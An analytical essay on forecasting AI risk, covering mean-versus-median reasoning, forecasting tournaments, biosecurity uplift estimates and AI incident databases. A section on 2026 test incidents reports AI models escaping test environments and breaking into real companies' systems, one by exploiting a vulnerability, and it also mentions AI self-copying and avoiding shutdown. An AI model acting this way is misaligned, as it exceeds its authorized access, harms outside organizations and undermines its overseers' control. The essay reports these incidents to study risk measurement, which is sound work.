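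### Averaging over possible worlds

Suppose an official is 90% confident that AI is fairly safe, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and gives a 10% chance to its being very dangerous, with a 50% risk. The mean risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%

The median is 0.1%, because the official puts more than half of the probability on that figure. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.001^0.9 × 0.5^0.1, or about 0.19%. The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean all summarize the same beliefs, but the arithmetic mean is about fifty times the median.

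The official needs the mean to make a decision before anyone knows which world is real. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard that removed the risk would cost 2. The expected loss without the safeguard is 5.09 units, so the official should buy the safeguard. The median and the geometric mean both put the expected loss below 0.2, so using either would lead the official to reject it wrongly. The mean is the right input even though neither world has a 5% risk, because the official can make only one choice, and it applies in either world.

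The median is the better figure for telling a journalist what the risk probably is. It is a poor guide to buying protection, because it would still be 0.1% even if catastrophe were certain in the dangerous world. The geometric mean is useful for combining several people's estimates when they differ by factors of ten. It keeps one very high estimate from dominating the result, which is sensible if that estimate is probably a mistake, but not if it describes a world the official considers 10% likely.

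For a risk that recurs, even the mean isn't enough. If 0.1% and 50% are the risks per decade, compounding the 5.09% over ten decades gives a 41% chance of at least one catastrophe. The correct figure is 10.9%, because a catastrophe within the century is almost certain in the dangerous world but unlikely in the safe one. Surviving the first few decades would also be good evidence that the world is safe, and someone who kept using 5.09% would ignore that evidence.

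If the price of the safeguard rises to 10 units, the action threshold becomes 10%. The mean is only 5%, so the official should not buy. But if a test could show which world is real, the official could buy the safeguard only in the dangerous one, for a gain of 50 − 10 = 40 units. The dangerous world has a 10% probability, so the test is worth 4 units. A more careful estimate that moved the average from 5% to 4% or 6% would be worth nothing, because the official would still not buy.

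Real tests are less reliable. Suppose this test raises an alarm in 80% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones. After an alarm the risk is about 24%, well above the threshold, and without one it is 1.3%. The test is worth 2.3 units, a little over half as much as a perfect one. That is still a good reason to pay to find out, for example, whether people could regain control of a misbehaving AI system, even if the result would barely change the average published risk.

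### Thousands of simulated worlds

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a much-discussed essay by Bates, applied this reasoning to AI using thousands of simulated worlds. Bates wrote it under the name Froolow for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker whose own central estimate of the risk was 15%. The essay starts from a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six steps. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, it must be hard to give those systems the right goals, and the systems must gain enough power to disempower humanity.

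Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the survey's central figures gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds, converted to a probability, was 1.6%.

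The results cluster near zero because a high answer can't offset a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain. Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilizations. They argued that even if the average number of civilizations is high, there may be a good chance that ours is the only one.

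The simulation doesn't support Bates's conclusion that people worried about AI had been systematically overestimating the risk. When the steps are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the method cannot lower the mean. Bates acknowledges that the simple mean stayed close to the Future Fund's estimate. Like the 0.19% in the official's case, the 1.6% is a fair summary of the orders of magnitude but the wrong number for calculating an expected loss.

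Drawing the steps independently is also a mistake, for the same reason as averaging each stage of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill before multiplying. If people who think AI will be hard to align also tend to think it will be hard to contain, Bates's method gives a mean that is too low as well as the wrong spread.

Critics of the essay also objected that it took the six steps for granted. If there are other routes to catastrophe, a low probability at one step no longer makes the world safe. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a related model in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. He argues that for someone with no evidence either way, the structural relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

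Bates's essay is more useful when it looks for the steps that best separate safe worlds from dangerous ones. The most promising was whether people could contain a misaligned AI. Respondents who called themselves experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. Bates recommended that funders spend more on questions like this and less on estimating the overall risk. That advice is sound even if one rejects the 1.6% estimate, though a spread of opinions is only a rough guide to how likely each world is.

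### Averaging over people

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such opinions on a larger scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts and written reasons as they argued with teammates, and they could earn money by persuading others.

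Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030 the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people who did this best also gave lower risks of catastrophe. This may mean that better forecasters worry less, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasting together.

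The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Each median also hides a good deal of disagreement. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

An average over everyone would therefore depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may also affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage lowered the estimates about a millionfold. An employee of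 the institute thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested whether they were.

The medians also average over different rates of AI progress. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A single forecaster who held both superforecaster figures would have to think AGI by 2070 was at most 22.5% likely. Someone who trusts the superforecasters about the dangers of AGI but is nearly sure it will arrive by 2070 should start from about 1%.

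Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence like good Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for support for their existing views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

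The *Roots of Disagreement* study tried again in 2023 with 22 people, who spent eight weeks on AI alone. The skeptics' estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The two sides were much closer on the chance of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the skeptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

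### Scoring the tournament's early forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
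| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000. But faster progress made all of them more likely, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not underestimating change in general.

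These forecasts were wrong, perhaps because people relied on a rate of progress that no longer held. One participant recalled that many superforecasters suspected a repeat of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. Wrong forecasts are a different problem from an accurate base rate that hides variation between cases. Forecasters who divided the old record of AI progress into finer groups might still have missed the acceleration.

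The experts did better on AI progress, but across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat simple rules such as assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress therefore do not necessarily mean that their estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

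### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

An average matters more when someone has to act on it soon. Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these medians for the experts.

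| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| As things stood | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards added | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The figures are rough. The experts gave a slightly lower risk for AI enabling half of non-experts to make a live virus than for AI passing a troubleshooting test, even though the first sounds worse.

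The median expert expected AI to reach the virologists' level on the test after 2030, according to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team.

The forecast of the date was wrong, but the 0.3% may have been a reasonable average when the experts gave it, since it covered both futures in which AI passed the test soon and futures in which it did not. A forecaster who held both the 0.3% and the 1.5% must have thought an early pass at most 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes 0.3%. Once the model had passed, anyone who accepted the experts' reasoning should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

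Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to require DNA screening. If the annual risk is 0.3%, a law can reduce it by at most 0.3 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would prevent at most 300 expected deaths a year. If AI can help half of non-experts make influenza, the two safeguards together lower the risk by 0.85 points, which would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. The legislator could reasonably reject the law in the first case and pass it in the second. To decide, the legislator needs estimates of the risk given what AI can do, with and without the safeguards.

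The number of deaths could also be far higher than the minimum in the question. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgment and reference class forecasting to estimate the risk from lone attackers. If AI gave another 10% of people with science degrees the ability to make viruses as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the annual risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is also an increase of 0.85 percentage points, but with an estimated 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

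All of this assumes that passing a written test is good evidence of what people could do in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, later tested that link in a randomized trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025, including some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

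The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual results were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, or only about five people against four if the groups were of similar size. Such a small trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, but a jump to 27% would almost certainly have shown up. The virologists overestimated the most, predicting 30% and 40%.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures don't directly revise the earlier 0.3% or 1.5%, because the panel was different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the drop suggests that someone who switched to 1.5% in April 2025 would have raised their estimate too much. The test measured knowledge of laboratory work, but novices with that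 knowledge on their screens still could not do the work.

The trial's result will also become outdated, since its models are already more than a year old. Parry and colleagues asked people what they would estimate the risk to be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median estimate was 0.7%, rising to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. A government could use these figures to decide in advance how to respond to each result. It would learn more from repeating the trial than from asking another panel for the overall risk.

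### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar events, but AI extinction has no reference class. The second is to calculate from a well-supported theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI risk, which depends on technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ by factors of a hundred or more.

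Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good track record, normally a reason to trust someone's judgment, can't help with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score.

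That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each receives outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and only the 800 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. An easier check can also catch exaggerated forecasts of rare events. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high, because at that rate at least one would happen about 95% of the time. This check is hard to apply to human extinction by AI, because there is no reference class from which to draw 300 similar events.

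Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment. They add that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has an incentive to report a figure near the top. Standard scoring rules reward reporting the mean, even when the median might better express what the forecaster believes. But a cost-benefit calculation needs the mean. The official considering two possible worlds would, without exaggerating, report 5% rather than 0.1%.

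Their deeper objection is that a government cannot legitimately use an expert's hunch to justify restricting what people can do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. It should be able to give reasons that a reasonable skeptic could accept. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risks, even if the risk from AI is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the danger.

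One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader also asked why a policy should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. This objection seems right, because a policy that has few downsides when the risk is negligible might also do very little when the risk is high, which is where nearly all of the expected loss is.

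Other defenders of forecasting point out that words such as "negligible" also express probabilities, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, and they take it as evidence that numbers communicate badly. But the example also supports the defenders, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how worried she was.

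A second reader thought a single probability fails for a different reason. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. There is no comparable figure for AI. Companies already make their systems more controllable to sell them, so nobody can say what "doing nothing about safety" would mean. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A milder conclusion is that the question should name the policy and what happens without it, as the epidemic study did for its two safeguards.

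Researchers have since tried to build the kind of model that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to break a scenario into measurable parts and ask experts how each part would change as AI improves. It also uses AI models to simulate experts. The method makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but many of the numbers still come from judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, for which experts can consult decades of incident records, with sophisticated biological attacks, for which the base rate is effectively zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still listed checking simulated experts against real outcomes as an unsolved problem, and noted that groups of human experts disagree too.

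Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He shows that the same 25% estimate can come from very different answers. One expert might have 25% of the possible evidence pointing to a catastrophe and 75% pointing against it. Another might have 0.1% for and 0.3% against, and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. These answers alone don't settle whether an official should act. But a little research could change the second expert's estimate a great deal, so the official has more reason to pay for that research before making an expensive choice.

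Sometimes the disagreement doesn't matter. One of the skeptics in *Roots of Disagreement* thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were far too high. That is correct for any measure with an action threshold below 1%, such as paying for the next laboratory trial. For a measure as costly as halting AI development, the threshold might well lie between 1% and 25%, and then a government would have to work out which figure was closer to the truth.

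## Forecasting AI incidents from past counts

Smaller AI failures, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to count. For example, lawyers file briefs with citations that a chatbot invented, and robotaxis block ambulances. An analyst can start from last year's count to forecast next year's incidents, but even a correct count may be the wrong number to plan with.

### How an event gets into the records

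Most published figures come from two records. One is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and is run by human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the editors a five-question test, which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, real harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. Editors add later lawsuits or news stories about the same event to the existing entry. The bar for harm is low enough that a court filing someone had to correct can qualify, but errors that stay inside testing usually do not.

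The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds events automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of news stories into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The software collects stories about an event for four days, so any later story is likely to become a separate event.

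Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. That is about 3,900 a year, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's count for 2025.

The counts also depend on what editors choose to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026. Only about a third of the first 122 describe events from those three months, and one dates from 2020. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of fake election videos there led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurred. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence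 incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

Automatic counting has its own errors. The OECD monitor has two entries, both dated 6 August 2026, for what appears to be one incident at Meta. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Counts can also be too low, because editors at the AI Incident Database sometimes put several related events under one title (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

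Anyone forecasting next year's count is therefore partly forecasting the behavior of editors and journalists. Even a perfect count could mislead in at least four ways.

### Exposure

If incidents involving an AI service rise from 200 to 300 a year while its use triples, the risk per use halves (1.5/3). An official who staffs an emergency team needs the count of 300, because every incident takes up people's time regardless of how many uses went well. A hospital deciding whether to buy the service needs the risk per use.

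The count rose 55%, from 233 to 362. If AI use grew by more than 55% over the same year, and reporting did not change, the risk per use fell. Nobody can calculate the risk per use for the whole database, because there is no agreed measure of "use" that covers chatbots, robotaxis and voice-cloning software together. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present the database's counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

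Aviation safety can be measured in deaths per passenger mile, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in that rate since 1970. The number of deaths fell much less, because people now fly far more.

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case in which researchers can check an AI incident count against a more complete record. Companies testing the cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation only to 0.199.

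Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles fell. They conclude that growth in driving, not increasing danger, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the incident counts came from the same news-based record that had compared poorly with the state's reports.

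Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven for calculating an incident rate. Abraham and colleagues instead used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and adjusted for media attention. By their estimate, the risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But a project's popularity among programmers is a rough guide to how many fakes people make with it.

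The OECD (2025) points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This ratio doesn't measure risk per use either, because it would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if every product stayed just as dangerous.

### Severity

Suppose 100 incidents cost an average of $1 million each. They might be 100 equal losses, or 99 losses of $0.1 million and one of $90.1 million. The count and the average are the same, but the two cases call for different precautions. A safeguard that prevents half of the ordinary incidents saves about half of the money in the first case, but less than 5% in the second unless it also prevents the $90.1 million loss.

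An incomplete record makes this worse. If the record held a random 20 of the 100 incidents, there would be an 80% chance that the $90.1 million loss was missing. In that case, the average loss would appear to be $0.1 million. Real databases are not random samples, and Atherton and McGregor expect them to overrepresent spectacular events. This makes a very large loss more likely to be recorded, but it also makes the average recorded loss harder to interpret.

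Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock describe the general problem in *On the Difference Between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A yes-or-no question, such as whether any AI incident will cost more than $1 million next year, limits how wrong a forecaster can be. But the harm to a company or government depends on the size of the loss, which may have no practical limit. Forecasting tournaments consist mostly of yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster can do very well in them and still be no help in estimating how much money to set aside.

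Taleb later criticized tournaments much more harshly, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False dichotomy alert* (2023). They wrote that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, and never to measure extreme risks. Like the defenders of extinction estimates, they argued that people who want expensive precautions against rare disasters must be relying on their own probabilities, stated or not.

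Another reply is to ask a series of yes-or-no questions about different sizes of loss. Suppose every incident costs at least $0.1 million, 10% cost more than $1 million, 1% more than $10 million, 0.1% more than $100 million, and so on. Each tenfold range then adds the same amount to the average loss, about $0.23 million. Losses between $100 million and $1 billion add as much to the total as those between $0.1 million and $1 million, though they are a thousand times rarer. This answers part of Taleb's objection, because the questions cover the expensive end of the range. But a year with 362 such incidents would have about a 70% chance of including none between $100 million and $1 billion, so past cases give forecasters very little help with the questions that matter most.

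### Shared causes

If 1,000 deployments of an AI system each have a 0.1% chance of failing this year, the expected number of failures is one. If the deployments fail independently, the chance of no failures is 37% and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. If they share a flaw and can only fail together, the chance of no failures is 99.9% and the chance of 1,000 failures is 0.1%.

If deployments fail independently, a response team that can handle four failures a year is almost always large enough. If they share a flaw, the team will almost certainly have no failures to handle, but any that do occur will be far too many for it to handle. Hiring one more person helps in neither case. The money would do more good if it were spent on finding the flaw or making sure that some deployments use a different component.

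An analyst can't tell from an expected count whether deployments tend to fail separately or together. A short record of past failures may not show this either, since several quiet years can easily occur in both cases. The analyst has to find out what the deployments have in common, such as a model, a supplier or a software update that reaches them all on the same day.

### When nothing has happened yet

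A count of zero also leaves room for risk. If each trial has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after 1,000 trials without an event, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.2% would produce a clean record of that length 14% of the time.

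The rule applies only to independent trials. Suppose the 1,000 deployments run for ten years without a failure. If they fail independently, that makes 10,000 trials, and the yearly failure rate is probably below 0.03%. If they share a flaw that, in any given year, makes all of them fail or none, there have been only ten trials, and the record is compatible with even a 26% yearly chance that they all fail.

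The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any event. If people notice only one event in ten, the limit rises to about 30/n. In more than half of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared in California, the AI Incident Database had no autonomous-vehicle incidents, even though companies were reporting collisions to the state every month.

Finally, future trials have to resemble past ones. No amount of safe driving on dry roads puts a useful upper limit on the risk of driving on ice.

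### The 2026 test incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

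Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the same outside firm, Irregular, supplied the tests involved in breaches disclosed by four AI companies, and that Irregular says the breaches were all part of one issue. A misconfiguration had left test environments that should have been closed connected to the internet. Irregular told the developers in late July. Each company made its own announcement, so the public heard about the issue in stages, and someone counting headlines would have seen four companies lose control of their models in two months.

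The Hugging Face case doesn't fit this description well. Reuters says that an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, which is different from using a connection that was already open. Constantin reports that OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for its incidents, so OpenAI seems to have had both kinds. A forecaster should count them separately, since checking for open connections would prevent the incidents they cause but not necessarily those caused by exploits.

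A count made before July would apparently have found no publicly known case of this kind. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. An analyst who assumed that all of them had gone safely would have put the risk below 3/141,006, or about one in 47,000 runs. In fact, six runs had ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500, which is twice that limit.

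This was an ordinary miscount, not a case of an accurate rate being misleading. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, and nobody had noticed, including the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

The corrected figure of one in 23,500 is accurate for those runs, but it averages over runs with very different risks. In a properly closed environment, a model can't reach a real company unless it first escapes. In an open one, the risk could be very high. Anthropic simulated the exercise in which its Mythos 5 model had behaved most worryingly, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Researchers already knew that the simulated case had gone wrong, and Anthropic is cautious about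 applying these figures to the real world. But even if the true rates are several times lower, they are still thousands of times the average.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million. That rate is 3,000 times lower, but searching transcripts of other activities did not change the risk of running a security exercise in an open environment. The seven runs were also not all independent evidence, because four were repeats of one exercise. The fictional company in that exercise shared its name with a real one, and all four runs attacked the real company.

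Whether the test environment was connected to the internet mattered far more than any count of past incidents. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that it was connected, but they could have found out. Anthropic's list of measures that might have prevented the incidents includes checking every route to the internet before a test begins. Suppose that one test environment in a hundred is open to the internet by mistake, that 30% of runs in an open environment do harm, and that runs in a closed one do none (invented figures). The average risk is 0.3% per run, so a company relying on that average and accepting risks of up to 1% would run every test. If it checked the connections first, it would run the 99 tests in closed environments and stop the one in the open environment.

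Closing accidental internet connections would not have prevented every unauthorized action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too. In Anthropic's own incidents, the models were running without the released versions' safeguards, and their instructions did not say which systems were off limits. An analyst estimating the risk of the next test would want to ask about its internet access, safeguards and instructions.

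Anthropic says its tests before release had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within its boundaries. The earlier tests were a different kind of trial, so however many came back clean, the 3/n rule could not put an upper limit on the probability of an incident in this one.

### Forecasts of AI incidents

Few people seem to have published numerical forecasts of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats forecasting as a natural extension of finding patterns in incident data and notes that forecasting is established practice in other safety-critical fields.

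Abraham and colleagues made one forecast, for self-driving cars. Their method assigns each month to a phase, and it classified February 2025 as "rapid expansion". A statistical model then projected a return to a calmer phase in which incidents continue but safeguards contain them. The forecast is hard to score because it predicts a label, not a number. The phases derived from the AI Incident Database also matched those derived from California's collision reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. So even if the forecast came true, it might reflect news coverage more than how the cars performed.

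Simple forecasting rules are easier to score after the fact. Someone who expected 2025 to repeat 2024 would have forecast 233 incidents for the AI Incident Database, 36% below the 362 its editors recorded. The previous edition of Stanford's report put the 2024 count 56.4% above the 2023 count. Someone who expected the same growth again would have forecast 364, two more than the recorded count. But one accurate forecast is weak evidence that a rule is reliable, especially since it is easy to pick the rule that worked once the result is known.

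The count is less predictable over shorter periods. Atherton (2025) covered 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) covered 108 for the following three months. The entry numbers imply 109 for February to April. An analyst would reasonably have expected about 106 for May to July, give or take 10 if entries arrived independently. The actual count was 148, four standard deviations higher. The search for Kosovo cases explains part of the jump. Even a forecast of 148 would have missed the Anthropic incidents, which became public at the end of July, after the cutoff for that batch.

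### What counts are good for

A count of recorded incidents is the right figure for planning work that depends on how many are recorded. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), or about four reports per incident. If its editors expect 150 new incidents next quarter, they should plan to read about 600 reports. Their workload is the same whether AI became more dangerous or an editor started looking for incidents in Kosovo. A regulator's complaints office can plan in the same way, though it should keep some staff in reserve in case one failure affects many systems at once.

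Counts can also show a trend if reporting stays stable. If newspapers cover 10% of incidents every year, the recorded total is far too low but its growth rate is correct. If coverage rises from 10% to 15% while the true number stays the same, the recorded total still rises by 50%. This is why mandatory reports like California's are much more useful. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from people in aviation, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA says they cannot be used to estimate the total number of events or a stable trend. People read those reports to learn what went wrong in each case.

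Insurers can predict their costs well from past counts when losses are numerous, small and independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses against errors by their chatbots, and each has a 1% chance of a $20,000 claim. The insurer should expect 100 claims, give or take about 10, and a total cost of around $2 million. A limit on each payout caps the size of a loss, so the insurer mostly needs to predict whether each business will make a claim. But the limit doesn't prevent many claims from having the same cause. If all 10,000 chatbots run on the same model and a bad update leads every business to make a $20,000 claim, the insurer owes $200 million.

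## Choosing which policy work to fund

A group that prepares testimony needs to know how likely a chairman is to take up a bill, because its preparation won't affect his decision. A foundation that pays for a campaign to persuade him needs to know how much the campaign would change that probability. This change is the *effect of acting*, which is the probability of the outcome if one acts minus its probability if one does not.

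### Why the likeliest success can be a poor grant

Suppose a foundation could fund a campaign to persuade any of three committee chairmen to take up an AI bill. Each campaign costs 10 units, and persuading a chairman is worth 100. The probabilities are invented.

| Chairman | Chance without a campaign | Chance with one | Effect | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 64% | 2 points | −8 |
| B | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 5 |
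| C | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | −9.5 |

Only B is worth a campaign. A is the most likely to act, but he would probably act without one. If the foundation paid for 100 campaigns aimed at chairmen like A, it could expect 64 bills to advance, but 62 of them would have advanced without its money.

The threshold is still 10%, as it was for preparing testimony, but the foundation has to compare it with a difference between two probabilities. The ranking of the chairmen also changes. A group choosing where to have testimony ready should start with A, but the foundation would gain almost nothing by choosing A.

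Averages don't help the foundation identify B. Without a campaign, the three chairmen have an average chance of 31%. B's chance is almost exactly that, but this doesn't show that a campaign would raise it by 15 points. The average effect of a campaign is 5.8 points. A foundation that could not tell the chairmen apart would be right to fund nobody, since three campaigns would cost 30 units and gain 17.5.

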